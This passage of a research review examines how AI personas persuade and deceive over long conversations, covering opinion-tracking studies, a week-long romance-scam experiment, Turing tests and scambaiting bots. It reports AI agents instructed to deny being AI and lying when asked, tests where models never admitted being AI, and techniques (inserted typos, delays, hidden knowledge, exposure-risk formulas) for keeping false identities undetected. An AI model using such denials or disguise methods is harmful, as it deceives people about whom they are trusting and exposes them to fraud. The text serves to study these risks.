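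The later experiments suggest that the errors did so little harm because the chance that the target notices an error, one of the factors in the three-factor model, was close to zero. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones.

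This is good evidence for the premise that persuasion tolerates errors, but only for errors that people can't catch from the conversation itself. A participant has to know the right figure or look it up to catch a false statistic about housing, and few people will do so during a paid 15-minute survey. But if a persona's daughter has become a son, the target can catch the error by scrolling up. The participants also had nothing to lose if the figure was wrong, unlike someone who is about to send money.

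### Slower gains, reversals and collapse

If the hundredth message persuades less than the first, three things may have happened. Each turn may add less than the one before, though the total still grows. Later turns may undo some of the earlier gains. Or the effort may collapse because the target stops listening or decides that the persuader is a fraud. The table gives invented figures for the total shift in opinion after each turn.

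| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gains | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Reversal | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Collapse | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only collapse resembles an agent's failure on a long task. If each turn merely adds a smaller gain, a persuader who goes on too long wastes only time. If the effect reverses, the persuader would have done better to stop at the second turn. Most experiments measure opinion only before and after the conversation, so in the second row they would record the final shift of 7 points but not the earlier shift of 9.

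### Opinion after each message

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a platform called PersuasionTrace, on which GPT-5 argued with Americans about questions such as whether social media make people stupid. Participants rated their belief again after each of GPT-5's messages. The paper analyses 255 conversations, one per person. The standard length was four turns, but the 106 conversations about a decision from the participant's own life could run from two to ten.

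The researchers sorted 84 of these belief records by shape and found two groups of nearly equal size. In one group, 44 people's beliefs hardly changed, shifting by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 people moved by 0.44 on average. They made most of that movement early, then drifted part of the way back and settled. The average across both groups, 0.23, is not typical of either one.

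The second group shows a partial reversal but no collapse, and even the reversal may be smaller than it looks. People do not rate their own beliefs exactly, so someone whose second rating is too high by chance will probably give a lower one next time without having changed their mind. The researcher also chooses how many groups the sorting method produces, so the evidence for the early movement is stronger than the evidence for exactly two types.

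Jiang and colleagues studied longer conversations, using GPT-4.1 to compare each participant's message with their previous one and label any change of stance. Human reviewers agreed with about 90% of the labels they checked. The share of turns with a change fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn, and changes were rare from turn 21 onward. The labels covered changes in either direction, so the decline means that people's stances settled, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's arguments in particular were becoming less persuasive.

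The late turns also come from an unusual group of participants. Participants had to send only five messages, and a random sample of 25 conversations averaged about nine exchanges. Those still arguing at turn 21 chose to continue for more than twice as long as most, and may have been the most stubborn from the start. The decline could therefore come partly from a change in who was still talking, as happens when doubters leave a scam early.

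GPT-4o changed its position more than the participants did. The researchers had told it to oppose each person's view, but after the debate its own rating had moved by 1.2 points on the five-point scale, usually towards the participant. In 44 of the 84 conversations with the standard chatbot, the gap narrowed mainly because the chatbot had moved, and in 22 mainly because the person had. The chatbot moved further when it had more information about the person. Persona drift therefore has a counterpart in open persuasion, where a model can drift from the position it was told to defend even though it isn't hiding anything, and each reply from the target gives it another chance to drift.

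### Stronger models and simulated listeners

Stronger models may gain more from extra turns. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran five models through six-turn debates and scored each debate after every turn. The stronger models kept gaining, while the weaker ones levelled off early. Smaller models sometimes repeated their arguments, which lowered their scores for conversation quality and for tailoring to the listener, but not always for persuasion. On this evidence, the weaker models ran out of new things to say rather than losing agreement they had already won.

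But DeepSeek-v3.2 simulated the listener in those debates, following a personality profile, and also did the scoring. Han and colleagues compared the simulated listeners with five real people, whose 50 conversations averaged three turns. The persuader's scores with each person correlated at 0.45 to 0.5 with its scores with that person's simulation. The comparison therefore covers the first half of the six turns, but the claim about stronger models depends largely on the second half.

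Simulated listeners may also be persuaded later than people are. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity to detect where in a conversation persuasion happens. The signal of persuasion was clearest in the middle of conversations of about 20 turns in which people asked each other to donate to charity, before the goodbyes, but in the last turn or two of dialogues that language models had written. A model playing the listener may hold out until the end because persuasion scenes usually go that way. If so, gains that continue up to the sixth turn are weak evidence about people, who in PersuasionTrace shifted early or hardly at all. Moore and colleagues also found that an ordinary language model playing the listener gave in too easily to a naive persuader.

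The two kinds of study also differ in their results on personal information. An AI system that talks to someone for months can learn a great deal about them, which is one reason to expect sustained persuasion to grow stronger. In Ψ-Bench, giving the models the listener's full profile raised the persuasion score by 18% on average. With real people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information increased an effect of 8.5 points by 0.4 points, or about 5%. Their study used participants' initial opinions, reasons and backgrounds, far less than a friend would know, but the result gives little support to the idea that political persuasion depends mainly on knowing the target.

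### Why collapse is missing

None of these experiments recorded a collapse, and they were unlikely to. A collapse usually requires the person to discover something hidden, and the AI system in these experiments had no false identity to maintain. The conversations were also short, and the participants were paid volunteers. Researchers are more likely to see a collapse where people don't know they are talking to an AI, as in a week-long chat that follows a romance-scam plan or in exchanges with undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit.

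The results still help to show when a hidden persuader would do best to stop. Suppose a persona has moved its target by 10 points and exposure would wipe out the whole gain. Another message is worth sending only if

(1 − h) × (10 + g) > 10

where h is the hazard rate and g is the gain the message would bring if it went well. For the suspicious target in the earlier model, with a hazard of 2% per message, g has to be at least 0.2 points. For the trusting target, with a hazard of 0.1%, 0.01 points is enough. If each doubling of the number of turns adds 2.6 points, the gain per turn falls below 0.2 points at around the twentieth turn and below 0.01 only after more than 350. An open persuader has a hazard near zero and can carry on for as long as the listener will.

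Diminishing returns therefore make exposure matter more. A risk worth taking for the large gains of the first few turns is not worth taking for the small gains later. A romance-baiting scammer, however, makes most of the money at the end, and so has to keep the conversation going until then, even if the target's affection stopped growing weeks ago.

### Weeks and months

Most of the persuasive effect of an open conversation fades after it ends. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

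The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. At a constant rate, an effect with 40% left after one month would have 1% left after five months and about 0.01% after ten, but the later study found 14% left. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and mostly different issues. Still, a slowdown would make sense if some people forget the argument within weeks while a few change their minds permanently.

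It matters less that persuasion fades when the persuader wants an action. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, typically about five turns long, raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity already had the money from the first. A scammer would also have the money before the effect faded, although what people do with a £1 bonus from a researcher is a poor guide to what they do with their savings.

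Repeated conversations might renew the effect before it fades, or people might tire of them. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help to answer this. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks, ten turns each time, and reported after every session how far their opinion had changed. However, only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, so a rise in agreement from week to week could again reflect doubters dropping out.

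*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that participants' rate of expressed agreement with the AI system rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over a month, with sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. They also questioned it less, while their independent thinking, as the researchers scored it, stayed at about 7%. Participants may express agreement without believing what the system says, and they may reasonably defer to a system that has been helping them recognise misinformation. But if people also question a persona less over several weeks, they are more likely to miss its later contradictions.

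## A week of chat with an AI or a human partner following a romance-scam plan

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) had each of 22 participants text for seven days with two partners, one human and one an AI with a false identity. The participants believed that both were human, which was necessary to test whether the AI's persona could survive its own mistakes. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, and ended the week with a small request. The paper also includes interviews with scam workers and tests of content filters, but only the experiment shows what happens when a persona makes a mistake.

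### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university community and its wider networks. Four took part only in a pilot, and ten of the 32 who enrolled in the main study withdrew, leaving 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. Participants thought the study was about how people form relationships online. They had to text each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day, without links, pictures, voice notes or calls.

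The AI partner posed as a freelance software engineer from Mumbai with women and as a social media consultant from Delhi with men. The human partners came from the university, had six hours of training, and used similar personas. All the conversations were platonic. They began with small talk and moved on to more personal subjects. On day four the AI pretended to be ill to win sympathy. On day five it mentioned that it was helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on day seven it asked the participant to install the app and review it. The human partners asked participants to install a puzzle app instead. Both apps were harmless.

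The study's rules made the partners less likely to be found out than they would be on a dating app. According to the fuller appendix in Gressel and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, so participants had little reason to wonder who they were. Participants also had to keep the study confidential until it ended. They could not show the messages to a relative or ask for a video call, which excluded most of the third parties and physical evidence that usually expose lies.

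### Why a plain chatbot would have failed

People would probably have recognized a chatbot connected directly to WhatsApp as an AI on the first day. It answers at once in long, flawless paragraphs, never writes first and doesn't account for a night passing between messages. Gressel and colleagues therefore built software around two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, to manage timing, style and memory. The software delayed replies, kept the persona offline at night, broke up long messages and sometimes restarted a conversation that had stopped.

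The model's memory consisted of a summary of each earlier day and the full text of only the most recent messages. Anything the summary left out was gone the next morning, which may be why the agent forgot a participant's name.

The software inserted small typos, and the researchers thought a believable persona needed quirks, small contradictions and lapses of memory, because language models are otherwise too consistent to pass for people. Typos don't help an agent that writes software, but they can help a persona seem human, since perfect spelling can give it away.

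### Trust and attention

At the end of the week, participants rated each partner from 1 to 5 on statements such as one about being able to confide in that person. Greenberg's WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) gives the averages as 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the human. Gressel and colleagues report a p-value of 0.007 for the difference. The 95% confidence interval calculated from that p-value runs from about 0.14 to 0.80 points, so the AI's lead is fairly secure, though its size is uncertain.

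The lead was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and for the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). It was less certain for reliableness (p = 0.076), which covers whether the partner would keep a promise or turn up to a meeting.

Participants also sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages, or two to four times as many as they sent the human. This makes the trust scores harder to interpret. An agent that is available all day and writes first after a silence will receive more messages than even a diligent human, and people may come to trust whoever they talk to most. One participant praised the AI as a very good listener, and another found talking to it almost addictive. The AI may have been better at conversation or just more attentive. The difference would matter little to a scammer, because keeping an AI system attentive costs little.

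According to the researchers, the human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, although Greenberg describes the human texter as an expert in romance scams. The result therefore shows only that an AI agent can win more trust than a newly trained amateur.

### Who installed the app

The AI persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, and the human persuaded 18%. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant. They report only the percentages, which correspond to about 10 and 4 of the 22 participants, and omit a number needed to judge whether the difference could be due to chance.

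Every participant received both requests, and those who gave both partners the same answer don't show which partner was more persuasive. The test therefore uses only the people who complied with one request but not the other. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be equally likely to have complied with either one. The exact p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

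| Complied with both | Only with the AI | Only with the human | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

The result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. If the two decisions were unrelated, we would expect about two people to have complied with both, which gives a p-value of 0.11. The overlap may well have been larger, because some people are more compliant than others in general. The AI probably was more persuasive, but 22 people are too few to be sure.

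The requests also differed. The AI persona had been talking about its work on the app since day five, so installing it was a favour to a friend, whereas the human recommended a puzzle app. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made participants suspicious. They could have swapped the apps for half of the participants to separate the appeal of the partner from the appeal of the app. Installing a legitimate app also takes a few minutes at most, so the 46% figure is weak evidence of how many people would have sent money.

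### Slips, doubts and excuses

The agent made some obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name and introducing itself to someone it had already met. Apologizing for being forgetful was enough to keep the conversations going.

In the experiments on political persuasion, false claims went largely unnoticed. Here the participant almost certainly noticed the slip, but the persona survived because the excuse worked. The chance that an excuse fails is the third factor in the earlier model, and it seems to be low for a forgotten name. We can't estimate it because Gressel and colleagues describe the slips as examples and don't count them.

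Participants' doubts usually came instead from how much the partner seemed to know. One participant became suspicious because the answers were so nice and caring, and asked the persona whether he was using AI to write them. The persona replied that he was typing between work projects. This didn't explain why the answers were so caring, but the participant believed it and became convinced that the persona was a developer who worked from home and missed his parents.

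People often suspected the agent was an AI because of its wide knowledge and endless patience rather than its mistakes. Forgetting a name, for example, is a mistake people make too, and an apology can give it a human explanation. A model that makes fewer mistakes could therefore become easier to recognise, unless its operator also makes it seem less knowledgeable and patient.

According to Greenberg, only one of the 22 participants concluded during the week, without help, that a partner was an AI. That is about 5%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 23%. If the agent sent 30 messages a day, or 210 over the week, the trusting target in the earlier model, with a hazard of 0.1% per message, would expose it in 19% of conversations, or about four of the 22. The suspicious target, at 2% per message, would expose it in nearly all. The participants were therefore at least roughly as forgiving as the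 trusting target.

The 5% exposure rate leaves out the ten people who withdrew, so the true rate among everyone who enrolled could be a good deal higher. Gressel and colleagues put the withdrawals down to a lack of time or interest, but a participant who finds a partner slightly odd may also lose interest. In the extreme case, if all ten left because they had recognised the AI, the rate would be 11 in 32, or 34%, though nothing in the study suggests that this happened.

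The daily minimum also helped the agent. Someone on a dating app can stop replying to a stranger who seems odd, but these participants had to complete seven days to be paid, so the agent nearly always had another chance to apologise after a slip. The experiment shows that excuses work on people who continue the conversation, but it can't show how many real targets would do so.

### Asking the persona directly

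An excuse also depends on whether the model will lie. Gressel and colleagues had instructed the agent to deny being an AI. In a separate test, they put five direct questions and challenges to each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, repeating each one 20 times. None of the 300 sessions produced an admission of being an AI.

Newer models deny being AI less consistently. In a follow-up that Greenberg reported in July 2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted to being AI when the questioner called the deception unethical and demanded an admission. When the questioner simply asked, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't admit it in either case. Such an admission is probably the hardest mistake for a scammer to explain away.

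Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Greenberg that the study doesn't reflect its current safeguards and that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers entire scams, including the appeal to invest, which is much easier to recognise than the weeks of friendly chat before it.

### Why 20 of 22 recognised the AI afterwards

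After the participants rated their partners, the researchers told them that one of the two was an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. One participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as obvious once you know it. In their view, participants looked back at oddities they had overlooked or explained away and now saw them as clear signs of a machine. Gressel told Greenberg that scam victims react the same way when they learn the truth.

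But hindsight bias can't explain why the answers were right. When participants chose, they knew that one partner was an AI but not which one. The bias could have made them too confident in their choice, but it couldn't have helped them identify the AI. If all 22 had guessed, about 11 would have been right, and the chance of 20 or more correct answers would have been about 6 in 100,000. The conversations must have contained tells, and participants must have taken in enough of them to use later.

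Being able to compare the two partners made the question a little easier for participants. Under signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements, someone who gets 91% right when choosing between two partners would get about 83% right when judging one alone, provided they thought a human and an AI equally likely. That is still far above the 5% who recognised the AI during the week.

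The rest of the gap could come from what participants expected. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a partner is an AI, then notices behaviour that is 20 times as common in AI systems as in people. The probability rises only to about 2%, so they could reasonably attribute the behaviour to personality. Once the researchers have said that one of the two partners is an AI, the same behaviour raises the probability from 50% to 95%. Participants could therefore have noticed these signs at the time but given them little weight, without their memories changing later.

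One way to test this is to ask people what struck them as odd before telling them about the AI. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. The researchers built an AI system that imitated one of them, using ten years of his messages, and had 20 of his friends play ten-minute chat games. The friends had to work out which of two players was him, and believed the other was a human impostor. When the two players were the AI and the real author, the friends chose the AI in 7 of 20 games.

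In interviews before the debriefing, players mentioned too many emojis, a greeting that came up three times in the same format, and a last message that answered everything at once. Nobody had yet mentioned an AI, so hindsight can't have produced these observations. When the interviewers then asked whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. Some of the players had evidently noticed signs of an AI but blamed them on a friend's poor impression.

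The game told players to look for an impostor, so they were watching for oddities more closely than someone making a new friend would. Some of the six may also have thought of AI only because of the interviewers' question. But the study shows that people can notice a telltale sign without drawing the right conclusion from it.

People also fail to notice tells. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) compared short answers by people and GPT-5 about the characters in brief stories. A simple statistical model could tell them apart 92.5% of the time using features such as length, typos and punctuation. Human judges, who knew that one of each pair came from a machine, had sensitivity scores of only 0.3 to 0.8, where 0 is guessing. GPT-5 scored about 2 as a judge. The participants in Gressel's study may have done so much better because they had a week of conversation to draw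 on instead of a few sentences.

Some participants in Gressel's study probably noticed oddities and excused them, while others missed them. The participant who asked about AI had noticed something and accepted an excuse, but others "had absolutely no idea", Gressel told Greenberg. Participants also wrote down why they had picked one partner as the AI. Comparing those reasons with the chat logs would show how often they had remarked on the same oddity at the time.

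Whichever was more common, the excuses kept the conversation going, but participants still remembered the slips, and one sentence from the researchers was enough to make them treat those slips as evidence. In a real scam, that sentence might come from a bank clerk or a news report. A persona that has explained away ten slips has left more evidence to reconsider once someone raises the question than one that has made none, even though it may look safer. An outsider's warning would carry less weight than the researchers' did, though, because the researchers knew for certain and a bank clerk can only suspect.

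### Judges who know that a machine is present

In a Turing test, people know from the start that they may be talking to a machine. In the standard three-party version, a judge texts with a human and a machine at the same time and decides which is the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 such games with a five-minute limit and 396 later games that lasted 15 minutes. In some games, the models were instructed to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang. The table shows how often the judge took the machine for the human.

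| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with a persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |

A warning alone therefore didn't protect the judges. With a suitable persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people did. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make. One judge chose a player as the human because it had made an error. This fits the forgotten name in Gressel's study, but here an error helped the machine even though the judges were looking for a machine.

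The judges made small talk in 61% of games, but asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective ways to identify the machine. They did best when they said something strange or tried to make the model abandon its instructions. People getting to know someone over a week mostly make small talk, and they rarely say strange things to test the other person.

At the end of their week, Gressel's participants faced the same choice between a person and an AI, and 91% chose correctly. Jones and Bergen's judges picked the real person over GPT-4.5 in only 27% of the five-minute games, and over GPT-5 in 41% of the 15-minute games. The models, personas and human partners all differed between the studies, so the gap may not show that people pick up more clues over a week, even without looking for them. Within the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more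 accurate.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) ran 37 games with no time limit, and only one judge mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They suggest that other models have passed because their tests had short time limits. But GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and even the later GPT-4o, when it had no persona, fooled judges in only 21% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The lack of a time limit may therefore not be the main reason GPT-4-Turbo did poorly.

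Temtsin and colleagues also criticise the personas. In 2014, the organisers of a Turing test announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more tolerant of its poor conversation. Temtsin and colleagues see the same device in later tests, where the instructions described someone young who didn't know much. The agent in Gressel's study had to apologise after it forgot a name, but judges who think they're talking to a boy writing in a foreign language already have an explanation for most mistakes.

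Other tests suggest that people who have been warned can detect AI fairly well, and can improve. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in timed group chats told AI participants from humans with 72% accuracy. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils tried to find the AI players in a group game. They did better on the second day, apparently because they remembered how the AI had behaved on the first. More contact can therefore raise the chance of detection when people know what to look for. Gressel's participants had more contact than any of these judges, but they had no reason to look for signs of AI.

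### From a week to several months

A week of data is weak evidence of how many personas would survive for months. If one in 22 of the remaining personas is exposed each week, 57% would still be undetected after 12 weeks. But the interval around the weekly rate is so wide that the true 12-week figure could be anywhere from 4% to 99%, and the rate may not stay constant.

A scammer may not need the AI to last that long. Gressel and colleagues point out that the AI often only has to build enough trust for a senior scammer to take over. But that stage alone usually takes weeks or months.

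Jones and Bergen suggest that Turing tests lasting an hour or several hours would be a better guide to long-running deception. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research proposal on AI systems that imitate particular people, proposes measuring the risk of detection over time in conversations lasting from ten minutes to six months. Parts of the system, such as its memory, would be switched off to see which failures matter most. Its authors know of no study in which judges talked to such an imitation for weeks or months to see when they would detect it and what would give it away.

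## AI posing as victims to keep real scammers talking

AI personas have already deceived scammers for weeks at a time outside the laboratory. In scambaiting, someone poses as a potential victim to waste a scammer's time or collect evidence, such as the bank accounts that receive stolen money. Volunteers used to do this by hand, but researchers now use language models because nobody has time to chat with hundreds of scammers for weeks.

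An AI posing as a victim reverses the roles in the seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues, whose volunteers had little reason to doubt their partners. Scammers invent identities themselves and try to find out early whether a target is worth the effort. A persona that keeps them talking should keep most people talking, unless scammers have their own reasons to overlook mistakes.

*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed case. Researchers at UC San Diego built CHATTERBOX, which ran 37 fictional personas, all Americans aged 30 to 79, with accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. The personas never approached anyone. When a stranger wrote to one, a language model composed the replies, and if the stranger wanted to switch to a private messaging app, the conversation moved to WhatsApp.

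### A 28-day conversation

In one pilot conversation, a scammer on Truth Social began by complimenting the posts of Jason, a fictional 53-year-old software engineer. Over five days of occasional messages, the scammer, who claimed to be a Ukrainian beautician, asked about Jason's age, job and routine and sent a selfie. In the twelfth message, the scammer suggested moving to WhatsApp or Telegram.

The scammer wrote to Jason on WhatsApp every day about meals and exercise. When the scammer asked for photos, Jason sent a computer-generated selfie. Jason said he tried to be in bed by 11 p.m., and the scammer claimed to go to bed at about 11:30. Then the scammer shared a link to a Bitcoin magazine, mentioned a relative's expertise and offered to teach him to invest. Jason asked a beginner's questions and said he had a little over $300 in bitcoin. On day 12 the scammer pressed him to install a trading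 app from outside the official app store.

Jason neither installed it nor refused. The researchers ended the conversation on day 28, and the scammer responded with an emotional appeal: "I'm very worried about you." The conversation had continued for 16 days after a request that a willing victim could have met in minutes. The transcript would look the same whether the scammer took Jason for a nervous beginner or doubted him but thought a few more messages worth the risk.

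### Seven weeks in operation

The full system ran from 7 July to 25 August 2025, and the language model cost about $2 a day at peak use. Of the 4,725 scammer accounts that contacted the personas, the researchers engaged 568. The conversations averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest reached 487 messages over 46 days. The deployment lasted only 49 days, so that conversation could hardly have run longer, and those that began in August had much less time available.

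The averages exclude conversations of fewer than ten turns. Many of the shortest took place before all the personas had WhatsApp accounts, but the cutoff would also exclude a conversation in which the scammer recognised the AI in the third message. Early exits matter a great deal for measuring how often scammers detect the AI, because a scammer has the least to lose by leaving at the start.

Most conversations were shorter than the average of 44 messages, and only a little over half had 26 or more. If the chance of a conversation ending had been constant after the tenth message, that average would imply a median of about 34. The chance that even one conversation reached 487 messages would be below one in a thousand. So the chance of ending must have fallen as conversations went on, or differed between conversations.

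Conversations that moved to WhatsApp were longer, with a median of 55 messages if they began on Bluesky and 73 if they began on Truth Social, compared with 19 and 21 for those that didn't move. Moving may have made scammers more engaged, or the more committed scammers may have been more likely to move. The same question came up earlier about the targets of scams, who may have grown more trusting or may only have seemed to because the doubters left.

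Some of the published figures disagree. Spokoyny and colleagues write in one place that more than half of the conversations lasted over 3.5 days, and in another that more than half lasted over 5, which suggests two different medians. They also write that scammers tried to switch apps in about a third of conversations, but later give 63.4%. Their breakdown by platform suggests that scammers asked to switch in 63.4% of conversations and that the switch happened in about a third. They give both 11 and 24 as the median number of messages before the request. The breakdown covers 765 conversations, not 568, perhaps because some accounts wrote to several personas. The 44-message average fits the count of 765.

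### Wrong times and impossible offers

In the pilots, the model wished people good morning when it was evening where the persona lived. It discussed weekend plans midweek, and after several days of silence it carried on without apologising. It tried to send selfies on networks where the system could not send pictures. Sometimes it wrote the scammer's next message as well as its own, or added a comment on whether its reply was appropriate.

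These mistakes differ from persona drift and from contradictions in a life story. Jason could keep the same age, job and bedtime throughout and still say good morning at eight in the evening. A language model has no clock, and the text of a chat doesn't show that three days have passed since the last line. The risk of such mistakes grows with the number of days a conversation lasts, not just the number of messages, so a 15-minute Turing test would rarely reveal them.

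The errors also differ in how easily they can be explained away. A greeting for the wrong time of day could pass as a joke or a sign of tiredness, unless the scammer has just asked what the persona is having for breakfast. A message containing both sides of the conversation is much harder to explain. The researchers greatly reduced these errors with ordinary software fixes, such as telling the model the persona's local time and which app it was using. They did not count the errors, so the pilots provide no slip rate for the three-factor model described earlier.

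The choice of model also mattered. In early trials, OpenAI models and Llama 3 wrote long, unnatural replies and refused to share personal details, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. Llama 3 sometimes produced only streams of emoticons. For a while the researchers had the model write several replies and picked the best by hand. The deployment used newer models, DeepSeek-V3 and then Kimi K2, which wrote more naturally.

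### How scammers tested the personas

In most conversations, the scammer asked at least one question to test whether the persona was genuine. Some asked to see who they were really talking to. Others mentioned how many fake people there were and asked directly whether the persona was real.

Scammers asked for a selfie in 20% of conversations, and the persona sent one in 9%. It met 84% of these requests on WhatsApp but had to make excuses on the other two networks, so about half of all requests went unmet. Spokoyny and colleagues do not compare how long scammers stayed after receiving a picture with how long they stayed after an excuse, which would show how much getting a selfie mattered to them.

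A photograph is weak evidence that a victim is real, because software can generate a face. A live call would be a stronger test, but SC Media's *Talk to the LLM* (2026) reports that scammers avoid one-to-one voice calls. Ariana Mirian, who studies these scams with a similar AI system, thinks a call might reveal that they speak poor English or are on the other side of the world. Scammers therefore can't easily demand a call to expose a text-only AI, as an honest person on a dating app could.

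One scammer also tested a persona with the code word "alaye", which some Nigerian scammers use to recognise one another and avoid wasting time on fellow fraudsters. The scammer put it in a long message about the nuisance of messaging apps. The persona apologised and asked what the word meant, as a real victim would have done. A model that displayed its knowledge more readily might have explained the term and failed the test. The personas' prompts included an instruction not to answer trivia questions, which probably helped to hide the model's knowledge.

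The code word was meant to detect other scammers, though, not machines. Passing the test shows only that the persona did not seem to be a Nigerian fraudster, which is easy for an AI.

### How much of the work people did

Human reviewers supervised the personas closely. They decided whether to answer each stranger, chose the first greeting from a short list and had to approve the first ten interactions with every scammer. After that the model could reply on its own, but a reviewer had to check the conversation after every ten further messages from the scammer and approve every selfie and every move to WhatsApp. Reviewers could also ask for alternative replies, edit the model's replies or write their own.

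The personas wrote only a third of the messages, so a conversation of 26 messages contained about nine from the persona. If "interaction" means one reply, people may have approved everything the persona wrote in nearly half of the conversations. The longest conversation probably contained about 160 replies from the persona. Most of those could have been sent automatically, but a reviewer would still have stepped in about 30 times, with a chance to correct any mistake. Spokoyny and colleagues do not report how often reviewers changed a reply, so their results describe the model and its reviewers together.

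*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) compares AI replies sent unchanged with replies that human operators could edit, a comparison CHATTERBOX lacks. It analyses a five-month operation in which ten personas emailed 2,638 addresses that scammers had used, and 1,285 scammers replied. For 120 days, operators read each AI reply before sending it but changed nothing. For another 34 days they could edit the replies, and they left 69% of them as they were.

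The operation aimed to collect details of mule accounts, the bank accounts through which scammers receive money. Siadati and colleagues report that 31% of the scammers who replied gave these details during the unedited phase and 34% during the edited phase. Their other figures imply 37% (332 of 891) and 34% (134 of 394). By either calculation, the difference is small enough to be chance. Editing may have led scammers to give the details sooner, but the edited phase was also shorter, which left less time for slow conversations.

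So a model can do this work over email with little correction, but email is easier than chat. Half of the scammers' replies took more than three hours to arrive, and conversations averaged 13 messages over 10.6 days, so the model had fewer chances to break character.

### What it means when a scammer stops writing

Conversations ended for many reasons besides the scammer recognising the AI. Reviewers closed some. If a scammer who was already talking to one Alex on WhatsApp asked a second Alex to move there, the system halted the second conversation because both Alexes shared an account. Other conversations ended when the scammer went quiet, because the personas never sent follow-up messages.

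A scammer's silence often has nothing to do with the persona. In the email operation, about half of the scammers who never answered had accounts that were already inactive. Scammers who go silent also sometimes return. In 13.5% of the email conversations, a scammer replied after more than a week, and in one the gap was 127 days. The longest exchange lasted 139 days and contained just 20 messages.

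In *Anansi*, Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026) ran into the same problem when they engaged 1,901 job scammers over ten months. Staff took over whenever an AI reply looked suspicious or artificial. Some scammers replied at first and then stopped, and the researchers could only suggest that their phone numbers had gone out of service.

The CHATTERBOX figures therefore give only an upper limit on exposure. After the first ten messages, the average conversation ran for another 34, of which the persona wrote about 11. If every conversation had ended because the persona was exposed, the hazard would be about 9% per message from the persona. In the earlier model, the hazard was 2% for the suspicious target and 0.1% for the trusting one. Both are below the 9% limit, so the true rate for scammers could match either.

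### Why a doubtful scammer might continue

A scammer who keeps writing doesn't necessarily believe the persona. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, model the choice as a balance between two errors. A scammer who drops a real victim loses a possible payment. One who trusts a fake victim wastes time and may reveal an account that a bank can then close. In a simplified version of their argument, it pays to continue if

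p × V > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the target is real, V is what a real target is worth on average, and C is the cost of continuing with a fake one.

If another week of chat costs a scammer $5 in labour and a real target is worth $100, the scammer should continue as long as the chance that the target is real is above about 5%. Even a scammer who is 90% sure that the target is a machine should keep talking, so a long conversation is weak evidence that an AI has convinced anyone.

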